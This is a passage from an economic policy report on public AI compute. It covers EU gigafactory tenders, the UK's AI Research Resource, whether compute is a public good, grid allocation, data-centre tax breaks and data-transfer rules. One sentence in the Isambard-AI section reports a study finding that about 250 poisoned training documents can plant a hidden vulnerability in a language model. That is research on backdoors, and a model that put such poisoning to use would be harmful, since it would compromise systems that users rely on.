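The call finally opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven gigafactories. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operations. In October, the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports. Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, but the lack of bids after 76 expressions of interest shows how little a non-binding promise commits a company to investing.

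On 5 November, the EU body in charge moved the deadline for one of the two lots again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to commit money. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to bid together, with a project linking sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Nokia would supply the network, while Nscale and Verda would provide the platforms for training and running models. Forming a consortium like this is one way to coordinate investments that depend on one another.

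#### How the public promise works

According to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, private companies pay to build each gigafactory, at a cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU and member states promise in advance to buy computing time once it opens. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match them.

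The promise reduces the risk that a data centre opens without customers. Unlike the guarantee in the two-investor example, it costs money even if the project succeeds. That money buys something useful if public researchers and agencies need the computing time, and is otherwise a subsidy.

The public promise may also be too small to change a cautious investor's mind. If states match the EU's maximum, it covers 34% of the cost of the computing infrastructure and a smaller share of the whole project. The investor in the example needed a promise of more than 40% of total cost. That threshold is only illustrative, but the comparison shows why a gigafactory is likely to need other large customers as well.

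Much of the public money is also uncertain. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) puts the funding on offer at €10 billion, while Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion is committed. According to Open Future, the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget and hopes to add €4 billion from the next one, which it has not yet adopted. Matching money from member states would double that €5 billion to €10 billion.

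If states match only the first €1 billion, seven gigafactories would share €2 billion of firm commitments, or about 6% to 7% of their minimum cost. A promise that depends on a future budget does little to reassure an investor who has to order chips now. The latest extension suggests that governments have a coordination problem of their own, since bidders can't complete their plans until they know what each state will pay.

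The tender allows hyperscale operators to fill the remaining capacity as major customers. The services they provide to their own users may be exempt from the gigafactory's sovereignty rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of Europe's new colocation capacity, because their long contracts help developers recover their investment sooner. A gigafactory that depends on the same companies would probably have found customers without public help.

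The case is stronger for a gigafactory that would serve many European firms and laboratories, each too small to support one alone. They can't easily sign a joint contract, so a public buyer could bring them together. But they can also rent chips elsewhere, and the EU doesn't know how many of them need a facility of this size. The tender calls for evidence of customer interest, and bidders can submit letters of intent as well as signed contracts. After the experience with the 76 expressions of interest, the Commission would do better to give weight only to the contracts.

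## Whether compute is a public good

A European gigafactory would serve researchers, among other customers, and several governments already give researchers free computing time. Supporters often defend this by calling compute a public good. In everyday speech that means anything that serves the public, but economists use the term more narrowly.

### Two tests and Samuelson's condition

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if its owner can keep out people who don't pay. Paul Samuelson based the modern theory on rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists now usually call something a public good only if it is neither rival nor excludable. National defence is the standard example, because protecting one resident leaves no less protection for others,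 and an army can't exclude a single house from its protection.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an hour on a chip | Club good: a dataset sold by subscription |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: a published research finding |

For a private good, the total is the sum of what each person consumes. For a public good, each person consumes the whole total, as Samuelson puts it in a passage that Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* reproduces. This changes how much is worth supplying. If MB<sub>i</sub> is what one more unit is worth to person *i* and MC is what that unit costs, a public good is worth expanding until

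MB<sub>1</sub> + MB<sub>2</sub> + … + MB<sub>n</sub> = MC

For a private good, each buyer's own marginal benefit should equal the cost, and an ordinary price achieves that.

Suppose three hospitals could all use a free model that reads eye scans. Each batch of training images improves the model and costs £30,000 to prepare. The first batch is worth £20,000 to each hospital, the second £12,000 and the third £8,000. Together the hospitals value the batches at £60,000, £36,000 and £24,000, so the first two are worth preparing. But no hospital acting alone would pay for even the first.

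The hospitals could share the cost, but each would do best if the others paid. In the encyclopedia's example, two people each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays for everything, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. This differs from a coordination failure, in which each investor wants to go ahead once the other does. A promise that someone else will pay for a public good gives people a reason not to contribute, so a guarantee can't solve the problem and governments usually resort to taxes.

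### Why an hour on a chip fails both tests

When one team's model is using a chip's full capacity, no other team can use that chip. Providers sell access by the hour and can cut off anyone who stops paying, so a chip-hour is both rival and excludable.

This is still true when the hours are free. The AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers, runs a competition for large scientific projects. The UK government's *AI open access call* offers up to 8 million GPU-hours and lets each project request between 50,000 and 1.4 million. Five projects at the maximum would leave at most 1 million hours for everyone else. Every project also gets a usage quota.

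A cluster with idle chips is closer to a club good than a public good. Like a cinema with empty seats, it can admit another user at little cost until it is full, but its owner can still turn people away.

Whether something is a public good in the economist's sense doesn't depend on who owns or supplies it. A bed in a state hospital is a private good because only one patient can use it at a time, while open-source software supplied by volunteers and companies is a public good because anyone can copy it. Governments may still have good reasons to pay for private goods such as hospital treatment or school meals. Musgrave used the term "merit goods" for things that people ought to have, whatever they would choose to spend on them. The case for giving every university AI chips may be an argument of this kind, which rests on a judgement about what researchers deserve or need rather than on a failure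 of the market to supply chips.

### The British government's argument

The evidence annex to Britain's Compute Roadmap blurs the distinction between public goods and goods that the government provides. DSIT writes that government intervention addresses "an existing market failure of the under-provision of public goods", and identifies the failure as too little public compute. But the annex uses "public compute" to mean machines that the government provides, and a small supply of those doesn't by itself show that the market has failed.

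The annex's main evidence is that a GPU cluster belonging to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, was oversubscribed by 350% in a year. Taken literally, this means researchers asked for four and a half times the hours available. If compute were non-rival, the cluster could have served all of them, so the figure is evidence that compute is not a public good.

The queue also doesn't show how much compute researchers need, because people ask for more of something when it is free. Suppose a cluster has 1 million hours to give away, and each costs £2 to provide. Researchers might request 4.5 million hours at no charge but only 900,000 at £2. The shortage would then come entirely from charging nothing. In defence of the annex, what academics can pay depends on their grants, so a project may be worth far more to society than its budget suggests. But a funder can't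 tell from oversubscription which applicants are in that position.

DSIT also points to high costs, including a price of up to £36,000 for one Nvidia H100 chip, and describes commercial cloud services as prohibitively expensive. Expensive equipment is not a market failure either, and researchers can rent chips instead of buying them. Training the eye-disease model RETFound took roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours, which would cost between £12,000 and £23,000 at an assumed rental price of £2 an hour. That is less than the price of one H100. For a small company with a good idea but no money, the problem is a shortage of finance, which a loan or an investment would address more directly than a public supercomputer.

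The annex projects that the public sector will need 0.2 GW of AI compute by 2030, 20 times the combined capacity of the country's two flagship AI supercomputers. Healthcare accounts for much of the growth. But the health service can buy computing as it buys scanners, so this forecast is a reason to plan its budget rather than evidence that compute is a public good.

### Research as the public good

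A better argument starts from what researchers produce with the compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which everyone can use at once, from any particular engine, which they can't. Similarly, everyone can use a published method for detecting eye disease at once, but not the chip used to train it. If the research would benefit many people who won't pay for it, and a lack of compute is holding it back, paying for the compute helps to supply a public good.

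Some of the work on Isambard-AI, the larger of Britain's two flagship machines, fits this description. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a study of language models by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Planting about 250 malicious documents in a model's training data was enough to install a hidden vulnerability, and a larger model needed hardly any more than a small one. Every developer can act on that finding without using it up. Another team, from Manchester and University College London, used 50,000 GPU-hours to train more than 600 financial forecasting models and published the models and the method.

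Other projects are further from the definition of a public good. The company Prima Mente received 1 million GPU-hours through the government's Sovereign AI Fund to train a model for studying Alzheimer's disease. Patients may benefit greatly, but a company can charge hospitals for a diagnostic test. A veterinary team at Bristol plans a commercial camera system that spots sick cows, and farmers would presumably pay for it. Such work may produce knowledge spillovers, as other industrial research does, but the public-goods argument is weaker for it than for open results.

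A government that relies on this argument should therefore ask for publication in return. In June 2026 Britain announced funding to give open-source developers access to computing (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). That comes closer to paying for a public good than giving free computing time to a company that keeps its model secret. Even an open model is partly rival, because anyone can copy the file but each user needs chips to run it.

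Published results also benefit readers in other countries, and their usefulness to a reader doesn't depend on where the chips were. Under Samuelson's condition, the sum of benefits from the tampering study would include those to developers in California and Shenzhen, but the British government has reason to count only the benefits to Britain. National governments will therefore tend to pay for too little research of this kind unless they share the cost.

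### What the AI Research Resource has achieved

AIRR began with two machines. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 Intel processors in Dawn at Cambridge. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in the two by 2030. The Compute Roadmap promises over £1 billion more to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030, as part of up to £2 billion for public computing. Applicants to the smallest access route can now also use a newer machine, Zenith, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

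Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get computing time. Researchers from universities, companies and other British organisations can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months. Small and medium-sized companies can get up to 20,000. The large scientific awards last six or twelve months and go to fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and medicine. Selected start-ups also receive hours through the Sovereign AI Fund.

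According to the University of Bristol, Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation of AIRR's early period by the consultancy London Economics, which found 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. These users had received free computing time, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would have done without it.

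The evaluation found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in that period, but that demand was starting to approach that capacity as the Sovereign AI Fund allocated more hours. Bristol reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both may be true, because a call offering a fixed number of hours can be oversubscribed while other parts of the machine have spare time.

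Salmon also describes a study of future needs by the consultancy Technopolis, which puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on chips equivalent to the H100, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The study also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of Britain's advanced compute demand. The two estimates can't refer to the same demand, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours and Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million a year, running non-stop. The 15% may reflect a survey in which, Technopolis warns, users of national facilities were probably over-represented. Neither estimate is a sound basis for deciding how many public chips to buy.

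#### Returns of six or eight pounds for every pound

A companion report to the AIRR evaluation estimates that Britain's AI compute investments return £6 for every £1 of public spending. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026), which UKRI commissioned from London Economics, estimates a higher return of £8.30 per £1 for the country's general-purpose scientific supercomputer. It puts the total benefits over five years at more than £4.2 billion.

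The University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* attributes £3.7 billion of the benefits to academic research. Of the £500 million spent, £100 million paid for the machine and £400 million funded research, so the estimate is mainly evidence that publicly funded science is worth having. Isolating the supercomputer's contribution would require knowing how much less the scientists would have achieved if they had the same £500 million but rented machines instead.

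An average return of £6 or £8 for each pound spent so far is also weak evidence of what expansion would return. Funders presumably choose the most promising projects first, so a resource 20 times larger would have to support less promising ones too. The return on expansion could still be good, particularly if a lack of chips is what holds those projects back.

### Programmes in America, Europe and China

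The United States has relied more on sharing and renting. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, a year after an official task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years. The pilot gave researchers and teachers time on existing federal supercomputers, along with cloud credits, models and data that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia contributed. It had no flagship machine of its own. By the summer of 2025 it had supported about 400 research teams, and the foundation was looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. Donated credits cost taxpayers little, but they leave researchers dependent on what companies choose to give.

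EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, buys and runs supercomputers. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI factories, which combine computing time with technical help. Researchers apply for time through scientific competitions, while start-ups and small companies can get it free for research and innovation. Spreading the machines over many countries gives more countries local expertise but makes it harder to assemble one very large cluster.

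Chinese cities have subsidised computing with vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting chips from a commercial data centre. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that at least 17 city governments had promised AI start-ups vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of computing vouchers in July 2025. Because the money goes to companies, the vouchers have little to do with public goods unless the companies publish what they make. Several leading Chinese developers do publish their models' weights, which gives the vouchers a public-goods justification that their designers may not have intended.

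All these programmes show how much activity public money can support, but none compares researchers who got computing time with similar ones who narrowly missed it. This would be easy to do in oversubscribed competitions, because reviewers score the applications and the projects just above and below the cut-off are of almost equal quality.

### Buying machines or paying the rent

A government that wants to fund research computing can buy a machine or give researchers money to rent one. If F is the cost of owning a chip for an hour, *u* the share of hours in which it is busy and *v* the running cost of a busy hour, then an owned chip costs

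F/u + v

for each hour of use. Bristol describes Isambard-AI as a £225 million investment. Spread over 5,448 chips and five years, that makes F about £0.94. With running costs of £0.40 and a rental price of £2 an hour, both of them assumptions, owning is cheaper if the chips are busy more than 59% of the time. If better chips make the machine obsolete after three years, it has to be busy 98% of the time.

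Ownership therefore suits large, steady workloads, while renting suits occasional ones. A Manchester team took two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, to adapt a weather model to predict British air pollution. A grant of less than £1,000 would have covered the rental. The project to train language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish has used over half a million GPU-hours. At that scale, a public machine could well save money, and it avoids having to find a large block of chips at short notice. Britain uses both methods, and AIRR's application portal also handles the UK government's *Cloud access call*.

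The government doesn't have to own a machine to keep sensitive data in Britain. Most training can use overseas compute, but DSIT makes an exception for health, energy, defence and public services, where it thinks sensitive data requires British machines. The Prima Mente project and a cancer project at King's College London both used National Health Service data on Isambard-AI, and the sensitivity of that data was a critical reason Prima Mente wanted a machine in Britain. A rule that data must stay in the country restricts where researchers may spend a grant, but a commercial data centre in Britain could also meet it if it were secure enough.

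Two benefits do favour a domestic public machine. The staff who build and run it gain scarce skills, which the AIRR evaluation counts among the results. The government could also take it over for hospitals and power grids if foreign services failed. By DSIT's comparison, Isambard-AI and Dawn together draw about 10 MW, a fifth of the 50 MW emergency reserve in the earlier insurance example. Researchers can wait a few months for their results, so a cluster that serves them in normal times is a cheap way to hold such a reserve. It would need tested open-weight models and connections to the services that might use it, all in place beforehand.

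### Inputs that governments cannot spread evenly

Data centres also depend on things that governments provide or control, such as grid lines and planning decisions. Juhász and colleagues observe that much public provision serves particular activities, although economists usually think of it as helping all industries alike. Infrastructure spending helps different producers depending on whether it goes to ports or roads, and on whether a new port is built near a copper mine or a steelworks.

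Hausmann and Rodrik (2006) named this predicament in *Doomed to Choose*. Even a government that refuses to favour any industry must decide where to build the next port, and its decision will favour one. It can compare the candidates and choose openly, or leave the choice to habit and whoever lobbies hardest. Hausmann (2023) later argued that industrial policy should supply the right mix of public goods instead of picking winners, and that governments can find that mix only by talking to as many industries as possible.

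Many of these inputs are not public goods in Samuelson's sense. A power line is rival once it is full, and its owner can refuse to connect a customer. Governments have to be involved because building a line requires permission and rights over land, but a developer who is the only user can still pay for it.

The inputs that data centres need differ in how narrowly they serve them:

- **Grid lines** go to particular places, and a large campus can take all the capacity of one. They involve the hardest choices.
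- **Planning officers** can work on any application, but an officer who spends six months on a data centre isn't working on housing. Developers can pay for the extra staff through fees, as long as the money doesn't buy approval.
- **Fibre** can serve many users along its route, and telecommunications companies build much of it themselves. Governments mostly need to allow access to roads and land.
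- **Training** is general if it produces electricians, who can also wire homes and factories. An employer may not pay for it, because a trained worker can leave. A course in the cooling system of one type of server hall serves far fewer people, and its operator has every reason to run it.

#### One line for a data centre or a town

Competition for grid capacity in Britain is severe. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) uses figures from a July 2026 consultation by the energy regulator, Ofgem. Offers in the queue for new demand rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. About 73 GW of that was for some 315 data centre projects, the 40 largest of which accounted for 31 GW. Only about 2 GW of data centres are connected now.

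Suppose a region can build one 500 MW line, costing £50 million a year, to either a data centre site or a growing town with new housing and factories. The table gives illustrative yearly values. The users' gain is what the connection is worth to them before they pay for it.

| | Data centre | Housing and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | £90 million | £70 million |
| Effect on other people | −£10 million | +£15 million |
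| Cost of the line | −£50 million | −£50 million |
| **Net gain** | **£30 million** | **£35 million** |

The data centre would win an auction for the line, because it can pay £90 million and the town's users can pay only £70 million. But the town is the better choice once we count the effects on other people. With slightly different numbers, the line should go to the data centre instead. Other industries' reliance on AI is not a sufficient reason to choose the data centre, because customers can use one in another region, while the town's residents need electricity where they live.

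Who owns the data centre also matters. If a foreign owner pays only the line's £50 million cost, its £40 million profit from the connection leaves the country. The host country then loses £10 million a year from the effects on other people and gives up the £35 million it could have had from the town.

The region might escape the choice with a larger line to a substation that both can reach. If that costs £75 million a year and both sets of users arrive, the net gain is £90 million. If the data centre never opens, it is only £10 million, which is £25 million less than the small line to the town would have brought. With *p* as the chance that the data centre opens, the larger line is the better bet when

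90p + 10(1 − p) > 35

or when *p* is above 31%. By the industry estimate that about a third of requests for power are serious, the decision is nearly a coin toss for an untested request. A large deposit would make it much easier, and would cover part of the loss if the developer pulled out.

Hausmann's advice to consult widely is hard to follow here because a data centre developer can send engineers and lawyers to every meeting about the route, while the future residents of unbuilt houses and the future owners of unbuilt factories have nobody to represent them. A planner who listens only to those who attend will tend to overestimate the value of the data centre relative to the town, so the estimates for both should be public before the route is fixed.

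## Choosing an instrument and counting its cost

A government with a good reason to want a data centre may still waste money by subsidising one. The developer might have built it anyway, or might keep most of the subsidy as profit, and a different policy might have brought the same benefit for less.

### What a subsidy has to achieve

Suppose a country offers a subsidy of S to a foreign-owned data centre. The subsidy is worth paying if

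p × B > (1 + λ) × S

Here p is the chance that the subsidy changes the developer's decision. B is the benefit an extra data centre would bring the country, minus the harm it would do, before counting the subsidy. λ is the cost to the economy of raising $1 of tax, which is more than $1 because taxes discourage some work and investment.

The developer collects the money whether or not it made a difference, so p affects the benefit but not the cost. Economists use the term "additionality" for the part of an outcome that a policy causes.

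In the Carnegie model, typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million to a 100 MW American data centre. With λ at an illustrative 0.3, a cash subsidy of that size costs the economy about $440 million.

| Chance that the subsidy changes the decision (p) | Benefit an extra data centre must bring (B) |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.44 billion |
| 50% | $0.88 billion |
| 30% | $1.5 billion |
| 10% | $4.4 billion |

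If the owner is domestic, the subsidy stays in the country, and the country loses only the cost of raising it, about $100 million. B must then include any loss the owner would make without the subsidy.

Judging by earlier estimates, the test looks hard to pass. A one-gigawatt campus on American grids, with a domestic operator, brought its host country about $80 million a year in net outside benefits. Scaled to 100 MW and discounted over twelve years at the Carnegie model's 6% rate, that comes to about $67 million. Alderson's £6 million a year in property tax adds roughly $90 million if each dollar of revenue is counted as worth $1.30. The total, about $155 million, leaves out corporate income tax and know-how, but it is only about a third of what a cash subsidy would require, even if the subsidy were certain to work.

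A tax exemption costs less than a cash grant when it attracts a data centre that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the government gives up tax that it would never have collected. It loses money only on projects that would have come anyway. The test still holds if B includes the tax that the extra data centre would have owed. With other benefits of $155 million, a tax exemption worth $338 million pays off if at least 74% of the data centres that use it would not have come without it.

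### How often tax breaks tip the decision

Forty American states subsidise data centres, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to CBPP, a think tank that studies government budgets. Few have seriously tried to measure p.

Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), the state auditor's summary of University of Georgia research, attributes 30% of the state's data centres to its tax exemption and estimates that the other 70% would exist without it. The state waived $474 million in tax under the exemption in the 2025 fiscal year. If the 30% used a proportional share of the exemption, the state lost about $330 million in tax that it would otherwise have collected from the other 70%.

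Evidence from other industries points to a lower figure. In 2018 Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, an American centre for employment research, reviewed studies of business incentives in general. He concluded that 75% to 98% of subsidised firms would have made the same choice anyway, according to AJC's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* (2026). AIER's *Plan of Record*, an outline for a study of data centre incentives, reports that the median of the 34 estimates was that incentives changed 12.7% of decisions.

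Virginia's legislative auditor was more positive. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) found that the state's exemption had a "sizable influence" on where data centres located, which is plausible for a mobile industry with several good sites to choose from. It also found moderate economic benefits per dollar, though the auditor warned that it lacked the information to estimate the full benefits accurately. It recommended keeping the exemption but looking for ways to rely on it less. The exemption cost $417 million over the eight fiscal years to 2017 and, by Brookings' figure, about $1.6 billion in 2025 alone.

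The answer probably differs between types of data centre. Bahar and Wright's revised work for Brookings finds that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres, where power, land and fibre decide the location. Site Selection concludes that these investments would largely have happened anyway. In colocation counties the share is 62%, so subsidies may matter more there (the test's p may be highest), but these data centres have the smallest employment benefits (the lowest B).

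A sales tax of around 6% can't amount to 62% of what a company spends, so the investment figure for colocation probably leaves out much of the tenants' equipment. The 2% figure may be too low. Ohio's rate is 5.75%, and IT hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so an exemption there would save nearly 4% of that cost at the start and more each time the operator replaced its chips. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that losing such exemptions could raise project costs by 7% or more. A saving of this size could well affect which of two similar states a company chooses, but it is less likely to affect whether a profitable company builds at all.

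### About a million dollars a job

Critics often express the cost of tax breaks per job. One widely repeated tally, of at least $811 million in abatements for 837 permanent jobs, comes from an analysis by David Jeans in *Forbes*, which Gardyasz (2021) summarised in *Data in the dark*. That is about $0.97 million per job, which matches the original article's figure of $1 million.

The tally is five years old and covers only what cities and counties gave up, so it leaves out the large state sales tax exemptions. More recent figures are of a similar size or larger. Nevada has approved a projected $457 million of abatements in return for promises of about 300 permanent jobs, or about $1.5 million per job, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevadans get few details into data centers receiving tax breaks*. Ohio has committed at least $2.3 billion. Amazon promised 1,058 jobs there, but Signal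 Ohio finds that pledges for the other facilities were about 30 jobs each.

These sums divide the cost by all the jobs at the subsidised sites, including those that would have existed anyway. If only 30% of the jobs in the *Forbes* tally were extra, and the cities and counties lost revenue only on the other 70%, the cost per extra job would be about $2.3 million. Bartik estimates that business tax incentives in general cost about $200,000 per extra job, as AIER reports. Customised services to businesses, such as training, cost about a third as much.

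The Georgia evaluation implies a much lower cost of about $39,000 in lost revenue per job in 2025, based on the 8,505 jobs it attributes to the exemption. The auditor's summary applies the 30% share to all economic activity connected with data centres, so the job count appears to include construction workers and jobs at other firms. The cost also covers a single year, whereas the other figures add up many years of tax breaks. A subsidy gets a much smaller return from a builder who works on a site for one year than from a technician who works there for twenty.

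Cost per job is also a poor guide to whether a data centre is worth having, because jobs are not its main product. If a small secure facility would keep hospitals running in a crisis, its value has little to do with how many people work there. But legislators usually justify tax breaks by the jobs they will create, and the tax breaks have created very few jobs for what they cost.

Supporters argue that the exemptions pay for themselves. An Ohio Chamber of Commerce report, which Signal Ohio describes, estimates that scrapping the exemption would cut the state's total tax collections by $500 million over five years, because developers would go elsewhere. That requires either a high p or large payments of other taxes. If T is the other tax that each extra data centre pays, an exemption raises revenue when

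p × T > (1 − p) × S

At Georgia's 30%, each extra data centre would have to pay more than twice as much in other taxes as the state waives.

### When an exemption is not a subsidy

Michel (2026), who works on tax policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the premise of these calculations. *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* argues that a generally available sales tax exemption for business inputs isn't a subsidy, because it makes the tax base more neutral.

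A sales tax is meant to fall on consumers. If a cloud company pays tax on its servers, it passes some of that on to the software firm that rents them. The software firm passes it on to a shop, and the shop's customers pay sales tax on a price that already contains tax. Jared Walczak, in a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, calls this "pyramiding". Pyramiding puts more tax on products that pass through many companies, which favours firms that do everything themselves. European value added tax avoids this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on their purchases. A European data centre therefore gets roughly the same tax relief as an American one with a sales tax exemption, though the European refund isn't usually called an incentive.

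The argument is right about how a good consumption tax works, but it only partly fits the actual programmes. According to JLARC, in 2019 a data centre normally had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs to qualify for Virginia's exemption. A small firm that bought ten servers for its own office would not have qualified. Walczak also accepts that states have structured the exemptions as conditional incentives. A state that wants a neutral tax should exempt business equipment in general and replace the lost revenue elsewhere. If it exempts only large data centres, it favours them over other investments that are still taxed.

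Michel, by contrast, opposes the federal tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing, known as Section 48D. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (2026) calls it a data centre subsidy and recommends that Congress let it expire on schedule. The two positions are consistent, since the credit pays part of one industry's investment while an exemption for all business inputs would favour none. Data centres benefit from the credit only to the extent that chip companies pass it on in lower prices. The security argument for subsidising semiconductors is also stronger than the one for data centres, so the credit may need to be judged separately.

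### States and countries that outbid one another

Virginia created its exemption in 2008 to attract one particular data centre. It broadened the exemption two years later, partly to compete with North Carolina, which had recently won a $750 million Google data centre and a $1 billion Apple one. According to JLARC's history, the state extended the exemption in 2012 and again in 2016, when it allowed tax-free purchases until 2035.

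An example shows why such offers spread. Suppose a developer will build a data centre in one of two similar states, and hosting it is worth 100 to either. If neither offers a subsidy, each has an even chance of getting the data centre, and that chance is worth 50 on average. If only one state offers 30, it wins and keeps 70. If both offer 30, each still has an even chance, but it is worth only 35. Each state does better by making the offer whatever the other does, so both make it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Each can then gain by outbidding the other, until the subsidy has used up nearly all of the 100.

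The country gets one data centre whichever state hosts it. If nine in ten of the data centres that Georgia's exemption attracts would otherwise have gone to another American state, a p of 30% for Georgia is only 3% for the United States. Most of the owners are American, so the country loses only the cost of raising the tax. Even so, each extra data centre would have to be worth more than $3 billion to the country to justify subsidies as large as those in the Carnegie model.

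One possible advantage of bidding is that it sends data centres where they are most useful, because a state with spare grid capacity gains more from a data centre than a state without, and so can bid more. This works only if bids reflect real benefits. A governor may bid high for the publicity, and has little reason to count pollution that blows into the next state. Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses*, a commentary, describes the result as a contest to give away the most money with the least oversight.

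Countries that bid against each other for a developer lose more when the developer is foreign to all of them, because the money then leaves the group. The European Union restrains its members with state-aid rules, which require the Commission's approval for most large subsidies to particular companies. American states face no comparable restraint. The World Trade Organization's main agreement on subsidies doesn't restrain this bidding either, because it covers trade in goods and computing is a service.

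### Who ends up with the money

Governments can also subsidise the firms that use compute, as Chinese cities do. Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year to firms that provide services based on large AI models. The aim is usually to give consumers cheaper and better AI products, but suppliers may keep some of the benefit.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market in which one company owns a large AI model and two competing firms, such as legal software companies, adapt it for their customers. The firms prepare their own data and pay the owner to train the model further on it. More training improves their products, and a subsidy gives them reason to do more of it by lowering the cost of computing.

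Consumers should gain more than the subsidy costs, unless the government also values the companies' extra profit. Qian and colleagues find that compute subsidies are effective for consumers only when computing and data preparation are relatively cheap. When these are expensive, measures that increase price competition between the two firms work better. Measures that make firms compete on quality, such as rules against misleading claims, help consumers in every case.

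In this model, a subsidy may become effective only as computing gets cheaper, which reverses the common argument, made by DSIT for instance, that the high price of computing is a reason for public support. A subsidy can also raise the profits of the AI model's owner and both firms while consumers gain. That would be a good result for a country that has all of them, but less good for one whose taxpayers fund the subsidy while the AI model's owner is in California.

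A subsidy can leave its recipients worse off. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that sells access to its model, a firm that builds an application on it, and a rival developer that arrives later. The firm gets better at using the first model with practice, which makes switching less attractive. The first developer may therefore charge a low fee at first so that the firm uses the model heavily and stays.

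A subsidy for each use leads the firm to use the AI model more at any given fee, which makes a high fee more profitable for the developer. Suppose the fee is 10 and the government pays the firm 2 for each use. If the developer responds by charging 13, the firm pays 11 after the subsidy, more than before. In the theoretical model, the developer then also shares less of the technical information that makes adaptation cheap. The firm does less with AI, and society is worse off even before counting what the government spent.

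Xu and colleagues also find conditions under which a small subsidy benefits consumers, the firm and both developers. The harmful case requires a developer with enough market power to raise its price, which is less likely where a firm can choose between several similar models, as many now can. A subsidy for buying chips also mostly raises chip prices if chipmakers can't produce more this year. A government should therefore check what suppliers charge after a subsidy begins, and should prefer support that firms can spend with any provider.

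### Requiring data to stay at home

A government can also use laws to increase demand for domestic data centres. Many countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, usually to protect privacy, so companies may process their customers' data at home instead.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested whether this happened in 158 countries between 2010 and 2024. They used an AI model to rate each country's law from 0 (no rules on transfers) to 6 (the regulator must approve every transfer), and a human reviewer agreed with all 20 ratings in a sample. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rates 4. They then measured how the number of new data centres changed in 71 countries after their laws reached that level, compared with countries that had not yet adopted such rules.

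Most countries saw no measurable response. The average increase was 0.7 data centres a year, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The clearest increase was in what Kässi and Lehdonvirta call downstream economies, where industries are closer to the final consumer and so probably handle more personal data. These opened about 1.3 more data centres a year, an increase of one-third. Richer countries may also have gained, though the evidence is weaker.

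Several checks support the result. The two groups of countries had similar trends before the laws changed. The laws had no apparent effect on cryptocurrency mines, which don't process personal data, as expected if the laws rather than general enthusiasm for data centres were the cause. Openings in neighbouring countries didn't fall.

The increase in downstream economies is no longer statistically significant once Kässi and Lehdonvirta correct for testing several groups of countries, unless they also limit the influence of extreme values. EU members count as separate cases although they share one law, so there are fewer than 71 independent experiments. The estimated effect on capacity, 79 MW a year against an earlier average of 17 MW, is hard to reconcile with a one-third rise in openings. The data record each site's latest capacity rather than its capacity at opening, which may explain part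 of the gap.

#### More local computing, less computing overall

The paper's model explains how such a law could increase domestic computing while reducing the total. If p<sub>R</sub> is the price of remote computing, p<sub>L</sub> the higher price at home and ω the share that the law requires firms to do at home, the average price becomes

p<sub>R</sub> + ω(p<sub>L</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>)

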